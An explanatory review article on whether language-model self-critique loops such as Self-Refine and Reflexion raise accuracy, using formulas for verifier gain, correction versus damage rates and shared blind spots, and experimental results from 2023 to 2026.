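# Whether AI self-critique corrects errors or only produces more variation

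## What a generate-and-revise loop is, and what counts as outside criticism

In a generate-and-revise loop, a *generator* writes an answer, a *critic* criticises it, and a *reviser* uses the criticism to rewrite it. Large language models (programs that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT) play these roles, and one model can play all three, with a separate instruction for each.

A generate-and-revise loop borrows from the way people work on drafts. Its weakness is that when a model criticizes its own answer, the критique may add no new information. Accuracy might still rise because the model had another try, because the request for criticism gave better instructions than the original question, or because someone used the correct answer to decide when to stop the loop. The dispute over self-critique is about whether it improves accuracy beyond these effects.

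### One loop on a short problem

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete run by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a school arithmetic problem. Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of attendees don't show up. She has invited 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. How much will she spend?

The draft takes a quarter of 16 to get 4 absentees, subtracts them to get 12 guests, multiplies 12 by 0.75 to get 9 bags, and arrives at $18. This is wrong because the 0.75 already allows for the absentees, so the draft has deducted them twice.

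For the critique, the researchers told the same model to review its previous answer and find problems with it. The model reported a mistake, multiplied 16 by 3/4 to get 12 bags, and arrived at $24. For the revision, they told the model to improve its answer using those problems. It repeated the critique almost word for word and gave the correct answer, $24, again.

The loop then needs a stopping rule. Huang and colleagues allowed at most two rounds. In one version of their experiment, they compared each answer with the known correct answer and stopped as soon as the two matched. A known answer used to steer or stop a loop is called an *oracle label*. In the other version, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. They call this second setting *intrinsic self-correction*, in which the model revises without information from tools, people, other models or known answers.

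The critique in this run places the mistake in the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is a figure the problem stipulates, and never mentions the double discount. It also contains a full new solution, so the reviser only had to copy it. The transcript doesn't settle whether the model found and repaired an error or just attempted the problem a second time. The instruction also presupposed that there were problems to find. Huang and colleagues print a companion run, on the price of a month's yogurt, in which the model starts from the correct answer of $75, and they label it a failed self-correction.

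### What Self-Refine and Reflexion feed back

Two methods from 2023 made such loops popular. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model $M$ and three prompts, each with worked examples. The first prompt produces a draft $y_0$ from the task $x$. The second produces feedback on the current draft:

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

where the double bar means that one text simply follows another. The third produces the next draft, and here the model receives everything so far:

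$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The model therefore receives written criticism and the history of drafts. The example prompts encourage criticism that is specific (it points to a phrase in the draft) and actionable (it proposes a change). For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, the feedback identifies the loop as slow and recommends the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2. Revision stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a score. In the standard procedure, the model receives no outside input after the task and the example prompts.

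*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an Actor, which attempts the task, an Evaluator, which scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model, which uses the score to write a lesson when the attempt fails. The lesson goes into a memory, which usually holds one to three lessons, and the Actor reads the memory before it tries again. In one example, the Actor must examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated house. It picks up the mug, fails to use the lamp and runs out of attempts. The reflection records that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the next trial should begin there, and the next trial succeeds.

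The source of the verdict varies, and much of the later argument depends on it. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues checked the model's answer between trials against the known answer, an oracle label. In the simulated house, they used either a language model's judgement or a hand-written rule that triggered reflection if the same action had brought the same response more than three times in a row, or if the attempt had passed thirty actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, and the system ran them.

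The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the methods are still in use. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine as one way to use more computation when answering, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements Reflexion with a memory of three written plans.

### Variation, selection and directed revision

A critique can do three different things to an answer, and a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself reveal which of them happened.

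A critique can cause *variation*, meaning that the model makes another attempt whether or not the first was wrong. A model that solves most problems of a certain kind may well solve a missed one on a second attempt, and asking "are you sure?" would be enough to prompt that attempt.

The loop can perform *selection*, in which the critic accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones. A yes or no from the critic is enough for this, provided it correlates with whether the output is right. A critic that rejects right and wrong answers equally often triggers new attempts at random, which doesn't change average accuracy.

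It can instead produce *directed revision*, a rewrite that is better than a fresh attempt because the critique identified a real error. For Christina's party, such a critique would have shown that the 0.75 already accounts for the absentees.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, similarly divide the critic's role between a yes-or-no verifier and a critique writer, so they can replace one without changing the other. Madaan and colleagues also considered the possibility that Self-Refine only produces more variation. They asked people to compare its output with four plain samples from ChatGPT, and people preferred the refined output to all four. This is some evidence against that possibility, but four rounds of feedback and rewriting can take nine model calls against the baseline's four, and the comparison measured preference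 rather than the number of errors corrected.

The first two of these ideas are much older than language models. The philosopher Karl Popper held that no logical path leads from observations to theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in his view, scientists start from a problem, make an imaginative leap to a conjecture, deduce its consequences and test them. A single genuine counter-instance refutes a universal law, but no number of observations can verify one. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed a similar account of creative thought, called blind variation and selective retention. *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (Gabora, 2011) summarizes it as a process in which the creator changes an idea in many ways, keeps the fittest results and repeats.

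In *Machine Guessing*, the philosopher David Miller describes science as an endless round of blind variation and selective retention. It differs from biological evolution in that reason operates at the selection stage, where it helps to eliminate bad guesses but cannot supply good ones. Miller writes that "all that experience can impart is that a mistake has been made." With luck, the learner then thinks of a better conjecture, but the old mistake may recur unless the learner can recognise the new conjecture as different. (Self-Refine keeps its history of drafts for a similar reason.) Miller accepts that people criticise and improve conjectures by deduction, but he denies that experience dictates the improvement. If the same is true of the generate-and-revise loop, the critic's recommended fix is another guess and needs its own test.

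Gabora objects that creative variation isn't blind. She says creative people generate few possibilities but do so intelligently, because expertise, strategy and remote associations steer them towards ideas more likely to be worthwhile than random ones. To the extent that this happens, the steering explains the progress, rather than selection. Her comment *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity* (2010) states the general rule that variation and selection explain adaptive change where nothing favours good variants as they are produced. She adds that each idea changes the standard by which the creator judges the next, so successive ideas never really compete. Dean Simonton, the theory's main defender, concedes that expertise and strategy play a subsidiary role. On competition, he replies that Picasso's later sketches for *Guernica* often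 joined the earlier ones without replacing them, so Picasso could still choose among them all.

The debate is about human creativity, but the first objection fits the loop rather well. A reviser that reads the old draft and the feedback does not write the next draft at random, and calling the revision directed means claiming that reading them makes the next draft better. The second objection fits less well because Self-Refine's feedback step receives only the task and the latest draft. Earlier attempts therefore cannot directly shift the critic's standard, although the reviser sees them all.

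### Does the critic have to be someone else?

In Popper's logic, a counter-instance refutes a law even if the law's author finds it, so criticism need not come from outside. Other people are needed when scientists decide whether to believe the counter-instance. Popper held that the statements scientists use to refute a theory must be inter-subjectively testable, meaning that other people can check them, and that a research community accepts such statements by agreement, much as a jury reaches a verdict. A person's experience may motivate the decision but can no more justify it than "thumping the table" can. Popper also wanted scientists to set the criteria for refutation before the test.

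On this account, an author may criticise their own work as long as others can check the criticism. Anyone can repeat the multiplication of 16 by 0.75, whereas GPT-3.5's statement that it had made a mistake is only an assertion.

### Two senses of "external"

Writers on self-correction use "external" in two senses. A critique may be external to the *answer*, meaning that it is a new pass over the finished text, perhaps in a session with no record of how the text was produced. Or it may be external to the *causes of the error*, meaning that the judge does not make the same mistakes as the generator. For example, an editor who shares the writer's misconceptions is external only in the first sense.

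Huang and colleagues sort feedback by its source. Internal feedback draws on the model's own knowledge and parameters, while external feedback comes from humans, other models, or tools and knowledge sources. A second language model and a calculator therefore both count as external. But the second model may not be independent of what caused the error, since the two models may have a *shared blind spot*, a class of errors that one makes and the other also misses. A narrower term, *outside signal*, is therefore useful for information that does not come from any model's judgement, such as a test run, a proof checker's result, a retrieved document or a measurement.

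An outside signal can reveal an error only if it tests the part of the draft that is wrong. The wrong draft about the gift bags misreads the sentence, but its arithmetic is correct: a quarter of 16 is 4, 16 less 4 is 12, 12 times 0.75 is 9, and 9 times 2 is 18. Checking these sums with a calculator would not have revealed the mistake.

Reflexion's self-written tests are only partly outside criticism. The result of running them doesn't depend on what the model believes, but the model chose the inputs and the expected outputs. Shinn and colleagues found that among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, another such set, where Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4. They attribute the difference to the quality of the tests.

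### Three positions

Huang and colleagues, and Stechly and colleagues, argue that self-critique is no substitute for an outside check. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one at first. They think feedback without outside information only adds to the prompt, and may pull the model away from an answer that was already its best. On reasoning tasks, they argue, models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is right, and the gains that earlier papers reported depended on oracle labels, weak first prompts or unequal numbers of attempts. They limit the claim to reasoning, and grant that a model may judge well whether a reply is inappropriate. Stechly and colleagues question the assumption that checking an answer is easier for a model than producing one. The assumption comes from classical complexity theory, and they think it doesn't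 apply to a system that works more by approximate retrieval than by computation. They propose that the model guess and a sound external program verify its guesses.

The second position is that a model can correct itself wherever checking an answer is easier than producing one. Graph colouring, one of the tasks Stechly and colleagues use, is an example. It can be hard to find colours such that no two connected points match, but a proposal can be checked by looking at each connection in turn. Madaan and colleagues compare self-correction to the way a person might write "Send me the data ASAP", see that it is rude and soften it. They argue that a model that misses the best output at first can often still give useful feedback on what it wrote. This depends on the model being able to spot its errors. Their method, Self-Refine, gained almost nothing on mathematics, which they attribute to poor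 checking, since ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that their method also depends on how well the model can evaluate itself, and expect the method to improve as models do.

The third position is that independence comes in degrees and that designers can increase it. On this view, most useful arrangements fall between a model critiquing itself and a perfect verifier. They include a critic that hasn't seen the generator's reasoning, a critic with different training, a critic that must run a test before giving a verdict, and several critics with one narrow criterion each. Stechly and colleagues doubt self-critique, but their conclusion comes close to this position. For real applications, where a single sound verifier may not exist, they expect a "menagerie of partial critics", each judging by the criteria it has access to, with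 consensus among them counting as verification. The value of that consensus depends on whether the critics make different errors.

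## What theory says a critic must do to raise accuracy

A few formulas relate the accuracy of a self-critique loop to the error rates of its parts. They show how good a critic must be to raise accuracy, though they don't give the error rates of any real model. They also show that some results that look like successful self-correction could come from chance alone.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

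Suppose the generator is right with probability $p$, and the critic only accepts or rejects. It accepts a share TPR of the right answers (its *true acceptance rate*) and a share FPR of the wrong ones (its *false acceptance rate*). The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

If a generator is right 60% of the time and a critic accepts 90% of right answers, the critic will accept 54 right answers out of 100 drafts. If it also accepts 30% of the 40 wrong drafts, 12 wrong answers get through, and about 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 80% of the wrong drafts, the figure drops to about 63%. If it accepts 90% of them, the figure is 60%, the same as without the critic. All three critics accept right answers at the same rate, so testing them only on right answers would not reveal the difference.

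Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the generator's accuracy from the accuracy of the accepted answers and call the result *verifier gain*. With a little algebra it becomes

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

so the gain is positive only when the critic accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ also makes the gain small when the generator is nearly always right. The critic with the 30% false acceptance rate adds 22 points to a generator that is right 60% of the time, but only 3 points to one that is right 95% of the time. A small gain on a strong generator is therefore weak evidence that the critic is bad.

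Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A strict critic that accepts 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones also reaches 82%, but the generator has to write about 15 drafts for each accepted answer, compared with about 1.5 for the more lenient critic.

When the critic rejects a draft, the loop can drop the question, in which case the formula gives the accuracy of the remaining answers. Or it can draw new drafts until the critic accepts one, which is called rejection sampling. Lu and colleagues have this second use in mind, and they state that the generator must have some chance of producing a right answer. Suppose the 60% generator always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. The first round of accepted answers would still be 82% right. But if the loop must answer every question, it will redraw on each unsolvable question until the critic accepts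 a wrong answer, and final accuracy will be 60% again. The critic's verdicts are still informative in this case, but the loop can use them only to decide which questions to leave unanswered.

Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the actual improvement from rejection sampling for all 144 generator-critic pairings of twelve models. The generator had up to ten attempts, and the last one was used if the critic accepted none. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement grew stronger as the limit rose from three attempts to ten. This supports using verifier gain to compare pairings, but it doesn't guarantee that a loop will obtain the whole gain, for the reason just given.

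### Rewriting answers

A reviser can also make a right answer wrong, so revision needs a second pair of rates. The *correction rate* $c$ is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the *damage rate* $d$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. One round changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - p\,d$$

and this is positive only if

$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the first of these an exact accounting identity, meaning it holds for any set of answers marked before and after revision, however the model revised them. He credits Liu and Meng with deriving the same threshold independently in 2026. The threshold rises steeply with the accuracy of the first drafts. The correction rate must be more than three times the damage rate at 75% accuracy, nine times at 90%, and nineteen times at 95%. Since no correction rate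 can exceed 100%, a reviser that makes more than one in nineteen right answers wrong cannot raise accuracy when the first drafts are already 95% accurate.

A reviser that corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones will lower accuracy if 90% of first drafts are right. In 1,000 answers, it corrects 10 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 18 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. If 60% of first drafts were right, the same reviser would raise accuracy by 2.8 points. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. A revision loop that helped an older model may therefore harm a newer one, even if both revise equally well.

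Comparing accuracy before and after revision shows only the difference between the number of wrong answers corrected and the number of right answers damaged. When Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its answers to 200 arithmetic problems, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that this fits any number of corrections from zero to nine, the number of answers that were wrong at first. The rates of correction and damage also depend on the questions, the prompt and any extra material, not just on the model, so a designer cannot look them up once and reuse them everywhere.

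### What a random redraw achieves

Suppose the "revision" is a new answer drawn from the same distribution as the draft, without using the draft or the critique. A wrong answer then becomes right with probability $p$, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability $1-p$. The ratio of these probabilities is $p/(1-p)$, which is exactly the threshold, so accuracy does not change.

At 90% accuracy, this empty procedure corrects 90% of the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones. Because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, it breaks as many answers as it corrects. A paper that reported only the corrections would make the procedure look effective. Examples of a model fixing its own mistakes therefore don't show that self-critique raises accuracy unless the paper also reports the right answers that the model broke.

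Real questions differ in difficulty, which lowers both the correction rate and the damage rate of a redraw, because a model is more likely to get a question wrong again if it got it wrong the first time. If a model always answers half the questions correctly and answers the other half correctly 80% of the time, overall accuracy is still 90%, but a redraw corrects only 80% of errors and damages about 9% of right answers. The ratio of the two rates is still nine, and it equals $p/(1-p)$ for any mixture of questions, where $p$ is overall accuracy. Comparing the ratio with this threshold is therefore safer than comparing the correction rate with a guess about chance.

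If the critic decides which answers to redraw, selection enters. On questions of equal difficulty, the loop corrects a share $(1-\text{FPR})\,p$ of wrong answers and damages a share $(1-\text{TPR})(1-p)$ of right ones, and one round adds

$$p(1-p)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

For the 60% generator and the critic with rates of 90% and 30%, redrawing rejected answers adds 14.4 points in the first round, bringing accuracy to 74.4%. Directed revision should exceed this baseline after one round if the critique locates real faults. If it only matches the baseline, the critic's yes-or-no verdicts account for the whole gain and its written explanations added nothing. The baseline is lower when questions differ in difficulty, and the only reliable way to find it is to run the redraws.

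Multiple-choice questions need a different allowance for chance. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) uses questions with four options and tells the model only whether its first answer was right. A model that guesses among the other three options after a wrong answer will correct a third of its errors on average, so correcting that many is not evidence that it understood what went wrong.

### Many rounds of revision

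If the correction and damage rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches a fixed limit:

$$p_\infty = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and damage cancel. For the reviser that corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones each round, this happens at 0.1/0.12, or about 83%. A generator that starts at 60% improves towards that level, but one that starts at 90% gets worse, falling to about 87% after five rounds because each round removes 12% of the remaining distance.

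Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and the path towards it. They write CL, for confidence level, for the share of right answers that survive revision, and CS, for critique score, for the share of wrong answers that become right. In the notation used here, CL is $1-d$ and CS is $c$. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is

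$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t(Upp - Acc_0), \quad Upp = \frac{CS}{1-CL+CS}, \quad \alpha = CL - CS$$

The researchers measured both quantities in a single round, used them to predict accuracy in the next rounds, and compared the predictions with five rounds of actual revision. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight sets of questions, though not in every combination. The predicted curves closely matched the actual results. When the researchers artificially set the starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, Llama3-8B ended up at the same accuracy each time.

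The fit is good evidence for the arithmetic but not for any effect of criticism, because the prompt in these experiments only repeated the question and didn't ask the model to look for faults. Accuracy can therefore rise and level off without any critique. The curve does show that the previous answer influenced the next one, since accuracy would reach its final level immediately and stay there if each new answer were fully independent.

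Yang and colleagues call $Upp$ an upper bound, but it is one only when accuracy starts below it. In one of their runs, Llama3-8B was asked "Are you sure?" about school arithmetic, and its accuracy fell towards $Upp$ from above. They also write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", which the algebra alone does not establish. A reviser that corrected half of all errors and made 1% of right answers wrong in each round would converge to 98% accuracy. Their conclusion therefore depends on the rates they measured, on models that are now old.

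Much of the early enthusiasm for these loops comes from a special case in which an oracle label stops the loop whenever the answer is right. Correct answers are then never changed, and Yang and colleagues show that accuracy tends to 100% for any correction rate above zero. For example, suppose a generator is right 60% of the time on four-option questions and replaces each rejected answer with a blind guess among the other three options. Its accuracy reaches about 95% after five rounds, with all of the improvement coming from the label.

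Constant rates are a strong assumption. Yang and colleagues justify it by feeding the model only the latest answer, so that the round number makes no difference, and they found the rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two-state chain (right or wrong) and describes it as a deliberate simplification that covers whether answers are correct and makes no claim about the reasoning behind them. Self-Refine gives its reviser every earlier draft and critique, so the next answer may depend on more than the last one.

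The formula also assumes that the critic judges an answer independently each time it sees it. With the earlier critic, whose acceptance rates are 90% and 30%, a loop that redraws every rejected answer approaches about 91% accuracy if each round brings an independent verdict, even on answers that passed before. If the critic always repeats its verdict on a given answer, accuracy stops at 82%, the same as with ordinary selection.

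### Asking the same critic again

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, tries to bound what repeated self-critique can reveal. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, now in its fourth version, and has not been peer reviewed, but its proof is short enough to check.

Let $G$ be the generator's answer, $T$ whether it is right, and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ the verdicts of $k$ critiques. Brilliant adds a hidden variable $Z$, which marks the kinds of question on which the model tends to fail both as generator and as critic. He then assumes that for anyone who knows the answer and $Z$, the verdicts taken together hold no further clue to whether the answer is right. Under that assumption

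$$I(T; A_1,\dots,A_k \mid G) \le I(T; Z \mid G)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The verdicts and $Z$ together reveal as much about correctness as $Z$ alone, because the assumption leaves the verdicts nothing to add. The verdicts without $Z$ can't reveal more than the two together. So the bound follows, and $k$ does not appear on its right-hand side: a hundred critiques face the same ceiling as one.

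The result depends entirely on this demanding assumption, which excludes a critic that goes back to the question and works out something relevant for itself. Brilliant says that proof checkers, test runs and independently trained models fall outside it. A model that reworks a sum and avoids a random slip the second time would fall outside it too. He also acknowledges that the choice of $Z$ can make the bound empty. Someone who defines the blind spots after seeing which errors got through can always satisfy the assumption, so the list of failure types has to be fixed in advance. He suggests using a published taxonomy of 17 error categories. Even then, the ceiling might be high. Whether a given model's critiques are informative only through a shared failure pattern, as the result assumes, still has to be measured.

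Brilliant also measures the evidence in one acceptance as $\log_2(\text{TPR}/\text{FPR})$ bits, where one bit doubles the odds that the answer is right. A critic that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones supplies about 1.6 bits. A critic that accepts 99% of wrong answers supplies at most 0.014 bits, however confident it sounds. When the critique is repeated, a reader may mistakenly add up the bits from each acceptance as if each were new evidence.

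A less extreme case than Brilliant's shows the size of the problem. Suppose 30% of the generator's errors lie in a blind spot that the critic shares, so it never catches them, and each critique independently misses 40% of the others. One critique then misses 58% of all errors. Five critiques together still miss about 31%, nearly all of them in the blind spot. Five critics with the same 58% miss rate but independent errors would together miss only about 7%.

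Repeating the critique can also discard more right answers. Suppose each critique rejects 10% of right answers, again independently, and one rejection is enough to discard an answer. The last column below gives the accuracy of the remaining answers for the 60% generator.

| Critiques | Errors missed, with a shared blind spot | Errors missed, if critics were independent | Accuracy of surviving answers, with the blind spot |
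|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 75% |
| 3 | 34% | 20% | 76% |
| 5 | 31% | 7% | 74% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.4% | 64% |

After the third critique, further rounds mostly discard correct answers because the critic can't detect the remaining errors. A loop that runs until the critic finds no more errors can therefore end up less accurate than one that stops early.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides errors in the same way, into detectable and blind, and follows them over time. In its simplest case, the detectable errors shrink by a fixed fraction at each step and the blind ones remain as a floor. In its refinements, the floor falls if fixing detectable errors also repairs some blind ones, and rises if a model is trained on its own output, because that reinforces the blind errors. The paper assumes that the blind region does not change, and calls this its least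 realistic assumption.

Software engineers faced the problem of independence forty years ago. In multiversion programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote among their outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, they should fail together on one in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor, and the researchers ran each program on a million test inputs. Each program was highly reliable, but the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence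 level.

Their experiment rules out multiplying the individual failure rates to get the joint one. A second version is still useful, since a vote helps whenever the versions don't always fail together. The experiment used different people working separately, whereas five critiques from one language model share their training and all their parameters, so there is even less reason to assume they fail independently.

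### Can a model add information to its own answer?

A broader objection is that self-critique cannot work even in principle, because the critique comes from the same model as the answer and so can contain nothing the model did not already have. Its mathematical basis is the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory that no computation on data can increase the information they carry about anything else.

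The theorem is true, but using it to dismiss self-critique would also mean dismissing proof checkers, which are useful. A checker's verdict is computed entirely from the proof, so it adds no information that a reader with unlimited time could not work out from the proof alone. Checkers are useful because working this out takes computation, which the theorem does not account for.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses encryption to show that processing a text can increase the information a reader can use without creating any. A text and its encrypted version carry the same information in the standard sense, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but a human reader who wants to know what the text is about can use only the decrypted version. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the claim that deterministic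 processes cannot increase information as one of three apparent paradoxes. Yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games, without human examples. The paper resolves the paradox by defining information relative to an observer with limited computing power.

Whether a critique can help depends on whether checking an answer takes less work than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and confirming that the printed clues are still in place. Finding the solution may take a long search. Logical satisfiability is similar. The task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a set holds. Twenty variables have over a million possible settings, but checking one setting takes a single pass through the conditions.

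Recalling a fact offers no such shortcut. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty can check it only by recalling the year again or by recalling something else that conflicts with it. The second method sometimes works, for instance if the model knows that a signatory had died by then. But if training left no trace of the right date, no amount of thinking will produce it, and here the data-processing inequality does apply. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for facts than for puzzles. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on mathematical and logical tasks than on others.

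Many tasks have some parts that are easy to check and others that are not. In the gift-bag problem, the multiplication is easy to check, but the misreading is as hard to catch as it was to avoid. Stechly and colleagues also object that a language model may not carry out an easy check even where one exists. For example, it might judge a Sudoku grid by its general appearance. The argument from easy checking therefore shows that self-critique can work on some tasks, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

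### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) turn this argument into a theory in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They accept that a model cannot create information it does not have. But it may have hidden knowledge, meaning that it can recognise good answers it seldom produces, and it then improves by making those answers easier to produce.

Their model starts with a base distribution $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and a *self-reward* $r_{\text{self}}$, a score that the model gives its own responses without outside help. *Sharpening* is any process that shifts the model towards the responses with the highest self-reward:

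$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y} \, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

The score could be a judgement in words, but the theorems use the simplest option, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. This is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest value is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for all inputs. A model normally writes one word-piece at a time, and a series of likely word-pieces may not form the most likely response. Sharpening exploits this gap between how easy it is to score a response and how hard it is to generate the highest-scoring one.

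Sharpening a model toward its most likely answers raises accuracy only on questions where the most likely answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and its wrong answers vary. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. If it answers each question once, it gets 48 right on average. A perfectly sharpened version, which always gives the original model's most likely answer, gets 70 right without having learned anything new. But it gets all 30 of the harder questions wrong, and with more confidence, while the original model got 6 of them right on average.

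Huang, Block and colleagues tried this with best-of-50 sampling, in which the model writes 50 responses and keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, the usual method of choosing the most likely next piece of text at each step. When the small model Phi3.5-Mini answered competition mathematics problems, its correct responses tended to have higher probability than its incorrect ones. The whole theory depends on this correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees it in advance.

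Training can also make sharpening permanent. In one version, the model learns to imitate the samples it rates highest. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this succeeds when the base model has enough *coverage*, meaning it already gives good responses a reasonable probability. In another version, reinforcement learning rewards the model for responses it rates highly and penalises it for drifting far from the base model. This version can do without the coverage condition if it deliberately explores unusual responses. Both versions still aim at the response the model itself rates highest, so neither can correct a wrong rating.

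Sharpening is a form of selection. It explains how a model could improve with no outside signal, which counters the claim that this is impossible. It does not support the idea that a written critique helps, because in the simplest version the model only compares finished responses by their probability and writes no critique.

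## Does accuracy rise when a model revises its own answer?

The simplest test of a self-critique loop is to score a model's answers, have the model revise them without outside help, and score them again. Researchers have run many such tests since 2023. In some, accuracy more than doubled, while in others it fell sharply. Much of this variation comes from differences in how good the first answers were and from other changes made alongside the critique.

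### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues used three sets of questions on which earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction: GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question, and GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 from each of the larger sets. The percentages of right answers, with and without an oracle label to stop the loop, were:

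| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two rounds, with oracle label | One round, no label | Two rounds, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

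With the label, accuracy rose in every case. Without it, accuracy never exceeded that of the first answers.

The labelled loop revises only wrong answers, so GPT-4's rise on GSM8K from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 must consist of exactly four corrections, as Reitich points out. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the other four would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 86% in two rounds. With its critiques, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%.

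The prompt probably explains much of GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA without the label. The wrong options in these questions often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to correct itself biased it towards picking a different option. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one that said the answer could be correct or incorrect. After one round, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the wording. No wording raised either model's accuracy above that of its first answers.

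Some of the drops are too small to mean much. With the default wording, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions out of 200. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, a difference of thirteen questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that self-critique didn't help these models than that it harmed all of them.

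### More attempts and better instructions

Huang and colleagues also tested *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The paper that introduced the method reported large gains on 100 problems. Huang and colleagues reused its prompts with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, and compared debate with a majority vote among independent answers.

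| Responses per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate improved on the 76.7% accuracy of a single answer, but voting improved on it more with the same number of responses. Accuracy also kept rising as more responses were put to a vote, while the second round of debate added nothing. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a kind of vote in which the model, instead of a tally, settles the answer. Debate probably does worse partly because the copies see one another's answers, so their votes are no longer independent.

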